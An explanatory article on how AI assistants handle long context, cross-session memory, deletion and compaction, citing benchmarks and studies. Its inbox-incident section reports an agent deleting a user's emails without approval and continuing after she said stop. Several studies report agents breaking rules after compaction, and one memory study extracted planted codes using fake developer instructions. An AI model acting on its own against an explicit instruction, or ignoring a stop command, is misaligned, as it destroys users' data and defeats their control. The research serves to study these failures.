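Caching also affects what developers do with old history. For an agent on Opus 5.5 with 900,000 tokens in the cache, each further request costs $0.18. If the developer deletes the oldest 90,000 tokens, the remaining 810,000 no longer match the stored text and must be cached again for $4.05. Each later request then costs $0.018 less, so the deletion pays for itself only after about 215 requests. Replacing the entire history with a 10,000-token summary saves money almost at once. Developers therefore have a financial incentive to keep everything or discard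 nearly everything, rather than carefully prune outdated or misleading material.

### Advertised and usable length

The advertised figure slightly overstates how much a user can send, because the window must also hold the reply. OpenAI therefore limits the input of GPT-6 Astra to 922,000 of its 1,050,000 tokens. How well a model uses the text it accepts matters more. Meta released Llama 4 Scout in April 2025 with an advertised window of ten million tokens, but had trained it on texts of no more than 256,000. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) introduces a public ranking of models on long inputs and warns that support for such inputs "does not equate to strong long context capabilities".

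A longer context window does not automatically bring equally reliable recall, and one reason is the arithmetic of attention. The weights in each attention head add up to 1, so a relevant token has to share that total with all the others. Each token's weight is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. If one relevant token scores 10 points higher than the rest, which all score the same, its weight among *n* tokens is *e*¹⁰/(*e*¹⁰ + *n* − 1). That is 71% with 9,000 tokens and 2% with a million. To restore the 71% at a million tokens, the model would need a lead of 14.7 points. This example is simplified, since real models have many heads and layers and can learn sharper distinctions in training.

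In its first demonstration, in May 2023, Anthropic changed one line of *The Great Gatsby* to make the narrator a software engineer at Anthropic, then loaded the whole novel, 72,000 tokens long, into a version of Claude. The model found the change in 22 seconds. The task was easier than it sounds because the changed line clashed with the text around it and the novel was almost certainly in the training data.

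Tests of this kind became known as "needle in a haystack" tests. The tester hides a sentence in a long text and asks about it, varying the text's length and the sentence's position. Soon after the release of Claude 2.1, the developer Greg Kamradt hid a remark about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park among essays on start-ups, and the model often failed to report it. Anthropic replied in December 2023 that the model tended not to answer from a single sentence that looked out of place. When Anthropic began the model's reply with a few words introducing the most relevant sentence, the score rose from 27% to 98%. A poor result in such a test can therefore come from the way a model responds as well as from a failure to find the text.

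How well a model uses a piece of text also depends on where the text sits in the window. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when that document came first but only 54% when it was tenth, slightly below the 56% it scored with no documents, relying on its training. Models have improved a great deal since then.

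By 2024 leading models passed the single-needle test easily, and researchers made harder ones. RULER, a set of 13 tasks from Nvidia, also requires a model to follow chains of references, combine information from many places and answer questions. Of the models in its first round that advertised at least 32,000 tokens, only half performed satisfactorily at that length. Mai and Attia took two of their five tasks from RULER. They took another from MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, which has become the usual measure at a million tokens. In the version that OpenAI published in 2025, it works like this:

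1. A program assembles a long artificial conversation in which a user requests many short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs.
2. Two, four or eight of the requests have identical wording, but the replies to them differ.
3. At the end, the user asks for one of those replies by number, for instance the second poem about tapirs, and wants it word for word.
4. Another program measures how closely the model's answer matches the original text.

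The needles in MRCR look like the surrounding text, so a model cannot find them by spotting something odd. For example, it has to find all the poems about tapirs, tell them apart and work out their order.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR v2 with a million tokens, the highest result among leading models at that length. It had reported 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released months earlier, on the version with eight identical requests. Anthropic had therefore been selling a million-token window since August 2025 with much weaker recall than its size implied. Mistakes were still common with Opus 4.6, although 78.3% is not the exact share of answers it got right, because the score averages text similarity and a wrong answer still shares some wording with the right one.

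Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which probably do better, though recall scores have become less prominent. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.2 with competing models covers 14 benchmarks in coding, science, computer use and other work, but none measures long-context recall alone. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, now lists its general long-context test among "legacy evaluations" and keeps a medical one as an extra. Long agent tasks test recall indirectly, since an agent that loses track of its earlier findings will often fail, but the results also depend on other aids, such as notes. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens", more than its window could hold at once, and credited the model's own notes for part of its improvement.

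Customer reports are similarly mixed. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that the million-token window made it unnecessary to write lossy summaries or clear old context. One customer quoted in the announcement raised its agent's window from 200,000 tokens to 500,000 and found that the agent used fewer tokens overall. Another, whose users load large files, reported 15% fewer compactions, so most still took place.

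MRCR also doesn't test whether a model will recall a standing instruction without being reminded, because its final question names the item to find. A user who wrote "delete nothing until I confirm" 600,000 tokens ago does not repeat the rule when she asks the agent to tidy a folder. The model has to connect her request with an old sentence that shares hardly any words with it, and a high recall score is only indirect evidence that it will.

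## Memory across conversations

A model begins each new chat without the user's earlier conversations, however long its context window. Cross-session memory fills part of the window with information from them before the user types anything. Memory systems keep only a small selection because loading every old conversation would be expensive. At $5 per million input tokens, 200,000 tokens of old chats would add $1 to the first request of every new chat.

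### From a remark to a later prompt

In the earlier example, a user planning a dinner mentioned a guest's peanut allergy, and her new chat about dessert started without it. With memory on, the allergy can reach the second chat in four steps:

1. During the first chat or some time afterwards, a model picks out details that may be useful later.
2. It writes them down, either as a separate note ("User's friend Ana is allergic to peanuts") or as a change to a longer profile of the user.
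3. When she opens the new chat or sends a message, the software fetches stored text.
4. The software inserts that text into the prompt, ahead of her question about dessert.

The note is then ordinary text in the model's context. Unless the software also fetches the original chat, the model has nothing to check the note against, so an error made in the second step carries over into every later conversation that uses the note.

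Outsiders have reconstructed much of this process for ChatGPT's original memory. The model saves a memory by writing it in a set format to a tool called "bio", which returns a confirmation. According to Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), saved memories then appear with timestamps in a section of the system prompt titled "Model Set Context". Manthan Gupta later worked out the order of the whole prompt, which DeepakNess' *How ChatGPT stores memories about you* reproduces. OpenAI's instructions come first, followed by temporary session details, long-term facts about the user, summaries of recent conversations and the current chat.

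The third step has two common designs. The software can insert everything it has stored, which is practical for a list of short notes, or it can search. In a search, a small model converts each stored passage and the user's new message into lists of numbers, and the software picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the message's. If the user asks about dessert, the search may miss a note about an allergy because the note's numbers aren't close enough to the question's.

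Fetching more passages makes such misses rarer but also exposes more of what the user wrote. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a searchable memory for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They stored users' messages word for word, with secret codes planted among them. When the software fetched six passages instead of one, the share of correct answers about the user rose from 46% to 66%, and the share of codes that an attacker could extract by questioning the model rose from 47% to about 90%.

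### Saved notes and inferred profiles

ChatGPT has had two kinds of memory. Saved memories are separate notes that the user can read in a list and delete one by one. For chat-history memory, the software draws conclusions from many past conversations and revises them as it processes new ones. In the dinner example, a saved memory might record Ana's allergy. Chat-history memory might add that the user often cooks for groups and likes recipes with little preparation, even though the user never said so.

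Neither kind of memory changes the model's weights, as retraining would, or preserves a conversation in full, as a long context window does. If the user wrote "I think Ana is allergic to peanuts, but I'll ask her", a long window holds the whole sentence, while a memory may record only that Ana is allergic to peanuts.

ChatGPT can save memories that the user didn't ask it to save, although OpenAI described saved memories in April 2025 as things "you've asked it to remember". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users, who had requested their data from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated it. By searching for the bio tool's confirmation message, the researchers found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the users. Only 84 (4%) followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". A search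 for set phrases misses indirect requests ("from now on, use metric units"), so the true share may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for most memories to have been requested. In the conversations that produced any memories, ChatGPT saved one about every 11 turns.

Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had written. They used GPT-4o to label the notes, and it marked 28% as containing personal data in the legal sense and 52% as containing psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. About a third of participants had health information in their notes, although OpenAI had said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving such details unless users asked. The labels are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators in only 74% of a sample.

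### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024, ChatGPT could already save details on its own. In response to feedback from testers, OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice for the general release that September. The notice appeared each time ChatGPT saved something, and users could hover over it to open the list of saved details and delete any they didn't want.

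The April 2025 upgrade, which let ChatGPT draw on all past chats, was at first unavailable in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Elsewhere, Plus and Pro subscribers got it automatically unless they had already turned memory off. On 3 June 2025 OpenAI began giving free users a lighter version, which drew on recent conversations for what the company called short-term continuity, while paying users got a longer-term profile.

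In its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI wrote that the 2025 upgrade had introduced the first version of "dreaming", a background process that goes through a user's chats and writes up what it finds. The first version only supplemented the saved notes, but the 2026 version can work without them. OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to serve it to free users to about a fifth, which made it affordable to offer them the same system.

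Saved notes also went out of date. A note that a user is travelling to Singapore in July stays in the list after she comes home, so ChatGPT may suggest restaurants in Singapore when she wants a takeaway in California. The new process is supposed to rewrite the note in the past tense once the trip is over.

Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports OpenAI's own test results. Compared with the 2025 system, recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, accuracy on questions affected by the passage of time from 52.2% to 75.1%, and adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. The new system still failed to follow preferences almost three times in ten. That may be tolerable for hotel suggestions, but it makes memory a poor place to keep a standing instruction such as "delete nothing until I confirm".

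The new system also shows users a written summary instead of the list. They can correct the summary, but OpenAI says it may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. Some users can switch back to the older list.

### What one profile contained

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025), programmer Simon Willison published much of the profile ChatGPT had compiled about him. He obtained it by asking ChatGPT to print everything under four headings that another user had discovered.

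| Part of the profile | Some of what it contained |
|---|---|
| Response preferences | Asks for playful characters, such as a dramatic pelican, but expects practical content; often checks facts against other sources |
| Past topics | Databases and programming languages; the carbon footprints of AI, electric vehicles and touring orchestras |
| Insights about the user | Lives in Half Moon Bay, California; watches birds and is especially fond of pelicans; experiments with cocktails |
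| Interaction data | Account 237 weeks old; local hour 6; 25% of recent messages rated good "interaction quality" and 7% bad |

A model that prints its own context can alter or invent parts of it. But the last section also gave the exact software version on Willison's phone, which the model could hardly have guessed. Much of that section came from software that measured how he used the product and graded the exchanges, rather than from anything he had said.

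The profile soon affected unrelated work. Willison uploaded a photograph of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a large "Half Moon Bay" sign behind the dog. When he asked why, it replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being there before. Such explanations are not always reliable, but he had not named the town in his request. In another case, he was testing how well a model could work out where a photograph had been taken, and had to start again when he realised that it could tell from his earlier chats that he was in Half Moon Bay.

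Correcting the profile would have prevented neither problem, because Half Moon Bay was the right town but irrelevant to both tasks. Willison had been content with the older notes because he could read them and delete the unhelpful ones. With the new system, he could no longer tell what was influencing a reply. He did concede that the details in the summary were well chosen and that a single silly conversation had not dominated it.

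The same mechanism can also help when the user hasn't thought to supply a fact. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a woman whose nurse suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT recommended a fifth based on laboratory results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

Willison proposed confining memory to a project, so that chats about woodworking would draw only on other chats about woodworking. OpenAI released such an option on 22 August 2025.

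### Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok

Gemini's memory began with notes that users wrote or dictated themselves. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car". 9to5Google (2025) reported that on 13 August 2025 Google began letting Gemini draw on past chats automatically, by default, for both free and paying users. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK were to get the feature some weeks later.

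Google now calls the feature Memory. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalise its replies. For users under EU or UK law, Google lists Memory among the features that rely on consent, and those laws do not count a pre-ticked box as consent. A related feature, Personal Intelligence, can also use data from the user's other Google apps. For users who have it, Google turns it on by default in each new chat.

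Anthropic moved Claude's memory from opt-in to opt-out in about six months. It launched the feature in September 2025 for companies and other organisations, and its *Bringing memory to teams at work* called it "fully optional". When memory reached individual subscribers, they still had to turn it on, according to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*. By March 2026 all users had it, including free users, and Syracuse University's guide to Claude said it was on by default.

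On 25 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*, Anthropic combined Claude's chat memory with that of Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended. It now saves separate topics during the chat, so a new deadline mentioned in one chat will be available in the next, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude does not save information about health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. It does not save some other information, such as immigration status and criminal history, even if asked.

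Microsoft's change is the most striking because in February 2023 it cleared a conversation after five turns. Microsoft says the consumer version of Copilot now keeps conversations for 18 months and can also personalise replies with data from Bing, Edge and other Microsoft products. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, Microsoft scheduled memory for July 2025, with the feature on by default. Personalisation from past chats was delayed several times, and Microsoft planned to complete its release by late October 2026.

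xAI added memory to its assistant Grok within a week of ChatGPT's April 2025 upgrade, as a trial that at first excluded the EU and the UK.

| Assistant, late 2026 | Default | How users see what it has stored | If the user deletes a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Opt-out on personal accounts | A summary that may omit details, or the older list | Saved memories from it can remain |
| Claude | On for individual plans and for members of most new organisations; off in older ones until the member turns it on | A complete list of topics | Memories from it remain |
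| Gemini | On at its 2025 launch; by consent in the EU and UK | A list of saved notes; the insights from chats are separate | Gemini stops using it to personalise |
| Copilot, personal | Opt-out | By asking Copilot what it knows | Copilot stops using it to personalise |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | On, unless an administrator disables it | A settings page | Saved memories from it remain |

### Deleting a conversation and its copies

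All of these companies tell users that they are in control of memory. Deletion is a good test of that claim, because someone who deletes a chat usually expects the assistant to stop using its contents.

Suppose a user talks to ChatGPT about leaving her job, and it saves a note that she is thinking of resigning. A month later she deletes the chat. The chat disappears from her account at once, and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with some exceptions. The note remains, and ChatGPT can still use it when she asks for help with an email to her manager.

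According to OpenAI, to remove the information she has to delete both the note and the chat, and also remove it from the memory summary and any other chats, uploaded files and connected apps where it appears. If she deletes only the note, ChatGPT can infer the same information again from the chat. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring the subject up less often but doesn't delete the information from its sources. She can't confirm that the information is gone by reading the memory summary, because the summary is incomplete. OpenAI may also keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days.

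Archiving a chat is not a substitute for deleting it. Willison concluded in 2025 that archiving kept a chat from influencing later ones, but OpenAI's current instructions tell users to clear archived chats too.

Claude's newer memory handles deleted conversations less well than its older one. In the older version, which a few organisations still use, deleting a conversation also removes its contents from the memory summary within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that in the newer version, the entries stay until the user deletes them. Users can see and delete topics individually, but they have to work out which ones came from the conversation they wanted to erase.

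Google's rule for Gemini is closer to what users probably expect, since Google recommends deleting a chat to stop Gemini from using it. But if human reviewers have read the chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

Chen and colleagues measured what remains when a system deletes an original but not the copies made from it. The memory they tested had two layers, the user's messages and summaries of key facts. They planted codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in the messages, let the software write its summaries, and had it carry out requests to forget the codes. They then tried to extract the codes with direct questions, indirect questions and fake developer instructions.

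| What the software deleted | Codes recovered from Gemma 3 12B | Codes recovered from GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| The code in the original messages | 21% | 22% |
| The code in both layers | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the originals therefore had no measurable effect. Only a fifth of the codes survived, but the rate was already that low before the deletion, because the codes were meaningless and most summaries had left them out. Personal facts such as an allergy or a planned resignation could well survive much more often, because a summary of key facts is supposed to keep them. The test could not measure this, since it counted only exact copies of the codes.

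The deletion experiment used 50 conversation histories and a memory system the researchers built themselves, so its percentages don't apply to ChatGPT or Claude, though its fixes are more likely to. The researchers tried rewriting the summaries from cleaned text, cleaning both layers and dropping whatever was left empty, and replacing the code with a redaction mark. All three methods worked, so at least for stored text, a company that keeps memories after a user deletes the chat has made a design choice. That choice is defensible in some cases, since a person who tidies up her chat list may still want the assistant to remember that she is vegetarian.

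### Temporary chats

Keeping information out of memory is easier than removing it later, and the main tool for this is the temporary chat. When OpenAI introduced it in February 2024, a temporary chat neither read existing memories nor created new ones. In late August 2026, OpenAI began allowing temporary chats to read existing memories, as Notebookcheck reported. Users now choose before their first message whether the chat is personalised. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that a personalised chat can read their memories and custom instructions, and that they can't change the setting once the conversation has started.

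A user who wants an answer unaffected by their profile, as Willison did for his photograph test, therefore has to choose "Unpersonalized". Even then, OpenAI may use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations.

Neither kind of temporary chat creates memories or contributes to training while it remains temporary. If the user saves one to her history, it becomes a regular chat that ChatGPT can draw on. OpenAI may keep a copy of an unsaved chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours. Claude's equivalent, the incognito chat, stays out of memory and the user's history, but an employer can still export it from a company account.

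Some settings with similar names protect less. A Claude user can turn memory off for a single chat, but that chat stays in her history, and Claude can find it when searching past conversations from another chat. If a Gemini user turns off Personal Intelligence in a chat, Gemini can still use that chat later to personalise a different one.

None of these modes limits what builds up within a conversation, so the model can drift in a long temporary chat just as it can in a regular one.

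## Compaction: replacing a long history with a summary

An agent that opens files, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes can fill even a large context window during a single task. Compaction lets it continue by replacing almost all of that text with a short summary, so its later work depends heavily on what the summary keeps.

### From threshold to summary

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the automatic version for developers:

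1. The software counts the input tokens and finds that they exceed a threshold, which the developer has set.
2. The model writes a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The software puts the summary into a special block.
4. The model continues from the summary, and later requests leave out every message before that block.

The threshold is usually just below the window's limit. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put it at 90% to 95% of the window for most coding agents. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a default of 90% in its testing software. Anthropic also lets developers write their own summariser.

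A prompt tells the model what the summary is for, and *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints two examples. Anthropic's default prompt asks for anything that would help the model continue the task, such as the current state and next steps, but does not mention rules from the user. The Pi prompt, used by the open-source agent OpenClaw, has fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences. When Wang and colleagues compacted 100,000-token histories with open-weight models, both prompts produced very short summaries, averaging between about 350 and 860 tokens.

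In most coding agents, the model that does the work also writes the summary, which is called self-summarisation. A smaller model can write it more cheaply, but the results are uneven. When Salle and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about as well as before at replicating research papers, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

Clearing old tool results requires no summary. A tool result is the text that comes back when an agent opens a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *Context editing* lists clearing separately from compaction, along with a similar option for old reasoning. Salle and colleagues' version keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent results and replaces older ones with a placeholder. It leaves the tool's name and the details of the request in place, so the agent can open the same file again. The user's messages also stay, so clearing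 cannot remove a standing instruction given in the chat, although it can remove one that the agent read in a file. Clearing only delays the window filling up, and Salle and colleagues combined it with self-summarisation.

Some companies also train their models for compaction. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, compacts its session whenever it approaches the limit of its window. In OpenAI's own tests, it sometimes took more than 24 hours to finish a task this way. OpenAI's announcement does not explain the training. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has its Composer model write summaries during reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. If the reward depends only on completing the task, this training should produce summaries that help complete tasks, but it would not teach the model to keep rules that are unnecessary for completing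 them.

### How it differs from a reset

A reset, such as the one behind Bing Chat's broom icon, discards the whole history, including the task. The user has to explain again what she wants and will probably repeat her conditions. After compaction, the agent still has the task and continues without asking her anything. Suppose she asked it to tidy a folder and added "delete nothing until I confirm". If the summary leaves out that condition, the agent will continue the task without it.

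The summary is also likely to leave out such conditions. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue, and a rule is often needed only to continue correctly. For example, the summary may keep a list of files the agent has marked as outdated but omit the instruction to leave them alone for now, because only the list helps with the next step.

Users rarely have a reason to look at the summary, and they cannot read encrypted versions such as OpenAI's. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* shows the same arrangement for Grok.

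### Eleven compactions in one task

Suppose an agent has a window of 200,000 tokens, the software compacts at 180,000, and each summary is 5,000 tokens. The first compaction comes after 180,000 tokens of work. The summary then occupies the first 5,000 tokens of the window, so each further compaction comes after another 175,000 tokens of work. The eleventh comes at 180,000 + 10 × 175,000 = 1,930,000 tokens, and the twelfth would come at 2,105,000. A task of two million tokens therefore needs 11 compactions.

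Suppose that each summary keeps a particular rule with probability 0.9. If the compactions are independent, the rule survives all 11 with probability 0.9¹¹ = 0.31. Each summary would have to keep the rule with probability of about 0.99 to give it a 90% chance of lasting through the whole task.

Assuming independence probably makes the estimate too pessimistic. Some rules are easier to keep than others. If half of all rules always survive and the other half survive each compaction with probability 0.8, the average survival rate at the first compaction is still 0.9, but 54% of the rules last through all 11. A rule that survives one compaction may also be more likely to survive the next, because it is now part of a shorter text. But a dropped rule returns only if the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a file.

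### The inbox incident of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that OpenClaw, which can manage a user's inbox and calendar by itself, had been deleting her email. She ran it on a Mac mini at home. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that her post drew nearly 10 million views and that speakers discussed it at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona.

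Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her account. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote.

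Screenshots in Futurism's *Safety Last* show that the agent then announced it would "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except what was on its keep list. Yue replied "Do not do that" from her phone and then told it to stop, but it continued. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there. When she asked about it afterwards, the agent acknowledged that it had violated her instruction and said it had saved a rule to its memory to show the plan, get approval, and then act.

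Windows Central reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete them. Yue herself attributed the failure to compaction. Her explanation is plausible, since the same workflow had succeeded on a smaller inbox and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had given the instruction only in the chat. But Yue also said that she had removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and might have missed some. The lost instruction also cannot explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, because those messages were new. Commenters pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", and her first messages were worded differently.

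### The same situation as an experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation to test whether compaction could cause such deletions. They filled an inbox with 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens, mostly from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had tools for listing, reading and deleting messages. It was told to review the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until the user said so. Once the history exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it with the Pi prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Continue" or something similar, and never approved a deletion.

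The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, deletions fell to 13.

The researchers produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of only 20 separate runs with five different phrases, so the zero is less certain than it looks. Deletions were still clearly linked to the loss of the instruction. Only 5 of the 20 summaries kept it, even though the Pi prompt has a heading for such instructions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) that continued from a summary without the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) that continued from a summary with it.

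To see how common such losses are, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions, such as "use metric, not imperial", and placed each in the first message of long histories of ordinary chats, work with tools, and web research. They then compacted the histories and had another model check whether each summary still contained the instruction. On average, 17% of the instructions survived.

For six of the instructions, they also let gpt-oss-120b act freely on a request that put the instruction to the test:

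| What the model received | Share of clear cases in which it followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| The full history without the instruction | 28% |
| The full history with the instruction | 73% |
| A summary of the history that had contained the instruction | 32% |
| A summary with the instruction added after it | 99.7% |

After compaction, the model behaved almost as if the user had never given the instruction. A window large enough to avoid compaction would not have solved the problem for this model. The second row shows that it ignored the instruction in more than a quarter of cases even when the instruction was still in the text, about 100,000 tokens back.

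### What a lost rule does to an agent's actions

*Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) used shorter histories and more models. Each of its nine scenarios begins with a rule, such as that the agent may not email anyone outside the company. The agent then does some harmless work, the software compacts the history, and the agent receives a new request for something the rule forbids. A program checks the agent's final action, for example by reading the address on an email, so the result does not depend on another model's opinion.

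Chen ran every scenario three times on each of seven models. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, they broke one in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. When the scenario contained no rule, the models took the action the rule would have forbidden in 47% of runs, so compaction undid most of the rules' effect.

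Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit of $100, compared with 6 points for prohibitions that models tend to observe anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A test that includes only obviously dangerous requests could therefore miss the problem.

GLM-5.1's perfect score depended on its summaries. When Chen had it continue from summaries written by DeepSeek's model, it violated the company rules in 53% of runs, compared with 7% when it used its own. In another test, GLM-5.1 committed violations in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule and in none after Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Since nothing else changed, this is the most direct evidence that the missing rule causes the violations.

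How often models broke a rule after compaction depended on where the rule was placed. Some agent software copies the system prompt unchanged past every compaction. In a test with three models and the five company rules, violations did not rise when the rule was in such a system prompt, but they rose by 50 percentage points when it was a user instruction, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool. Cross-session memory therefore protects a rule only if the software reloads the rule after compaction or keeps it out of the text to be summarised.

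Chen's histories were only a few thousand tokens long, and the summaries had a deliberately tight word limit, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for everyday use. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds.

### Good scores and missing rules

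Salle and colleagues found that the best agents mostly perform adequately despite how much compaction loses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro long tasks: replicating research papers, rebuilding a program from its executable file and documentation, and training a small language model. They varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and about two at the highest.

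Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored much the same at every compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex has a 400,000-token window, and its score for replicating papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction came at 160,000 tokens instead of 260,000. Gemini rarely reached a compaction, so its results are weak evidence. The researchers could afford only a few tasks and two runs per setting, and the scores for training models varied too much to support a conclusion. Still, there is no sign that 15 summaries in a row worsened GPT-5.4's performance.

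Salle and colleagues attribute this to the way benchmarks work. The goal is fixed, no user interrupts, and the agent saves its progress in files, so it can read again most of what a summary leaves out. Rules are different because they often exist only in the conversation. The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no wrapping of the original in new code. The summaries lost them at the following rate, although the prompt expressly asked for constraints that should persist:

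| Compaction in the run | Average number of the three rules missing |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

About 31% of the rules were missing after the first compaction and about 64% after the tenth. If each later compaction had independently removed 31% of the remaining rules, more than 97% would have been missing by then. One reason the losses were smaller is that the models differed in how many rules they omitted. On average, summaries by Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

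The researchers also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents from SWE-chat, a public collection. They found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and 81% of these survived in the next summary. Descriptions of what to build were lost least often, at 6%. Instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, were lost 36% of the time, and limits on what the agent could touch were lost 37% of the time.

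It is less certain whether these losses led to misconduct. In the real sessions, agents violated 29% of the dropped constraints that became relevant again and 19% of the preserved ones. In the program-rebuilding task, agents broke a missing rule in 0.6% of cases and a preserved one in 0.3%. Both differences are in the same direction as Chen's results but could be due to chance. Most of Opus 4.6's violations in the program-rebuilding task began before the first compaction.

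The results are compatible, because Chen and Wang and colleagues tempted the agent to break a rule after each compaction. In ordinary work, a lost rule often stops mattering. Half of the constraints dropped in the real sessions never came up again. Compaction can clearly cause violations, but how often it does so in practice is still unknown.

### Why the retention figures differ

An average of 17% in one study and 81% in another looks like a contradiction. The details remove most of it:

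| Test | Who wrote the summaries | Instructions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, instructions inserted into 100,000-token histories | Three open-weight models | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues, instructions inserted into 220,000-token histories | GPT-5.4-mini | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues, constraints from real software projects | Three open-weight models | 25% |
| Salle and colleagues, program-rebuilding task, first compaction | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 69% |
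| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | Models in Claude Code | 81% |

The 17% is an average over everything Wang and colleagues tried on the inserted instructions. It includes two methods that don't write a summary, keeping only the last five turns and deleting less informative words. Those two preserved almost nothing. Results also differ greatly between models, even within one study. In the program-rebuilding task, summaries by Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%.

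The studies also counted different kinds of instructions. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions described product features, which a summary of the task would naturally mention. Wang and colleagues excluded such requirements because they counted only instructions that could disappear without changing the task. Without the feature requirements, the share of constraints that survived in the real sessions falls from 81% to 74%. The check for the real sessions was also less strict, since it accepted a clear implication, whereas Wang and colleagues required the summary to state the instruction.

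Finally, Wang and colleagues gave each instruction once, at the start, and followed it with 100,000 tokens of other material. This placement makes the summariser's task harder. With the Pi prompt and gpt-oss-120b, 36% of instructions survived when placed in the first message of a tool-using history, 57% when placed in the middle and 80% when placed in the last message. Users in real sessions state rules at any point and sometimes repeat them.

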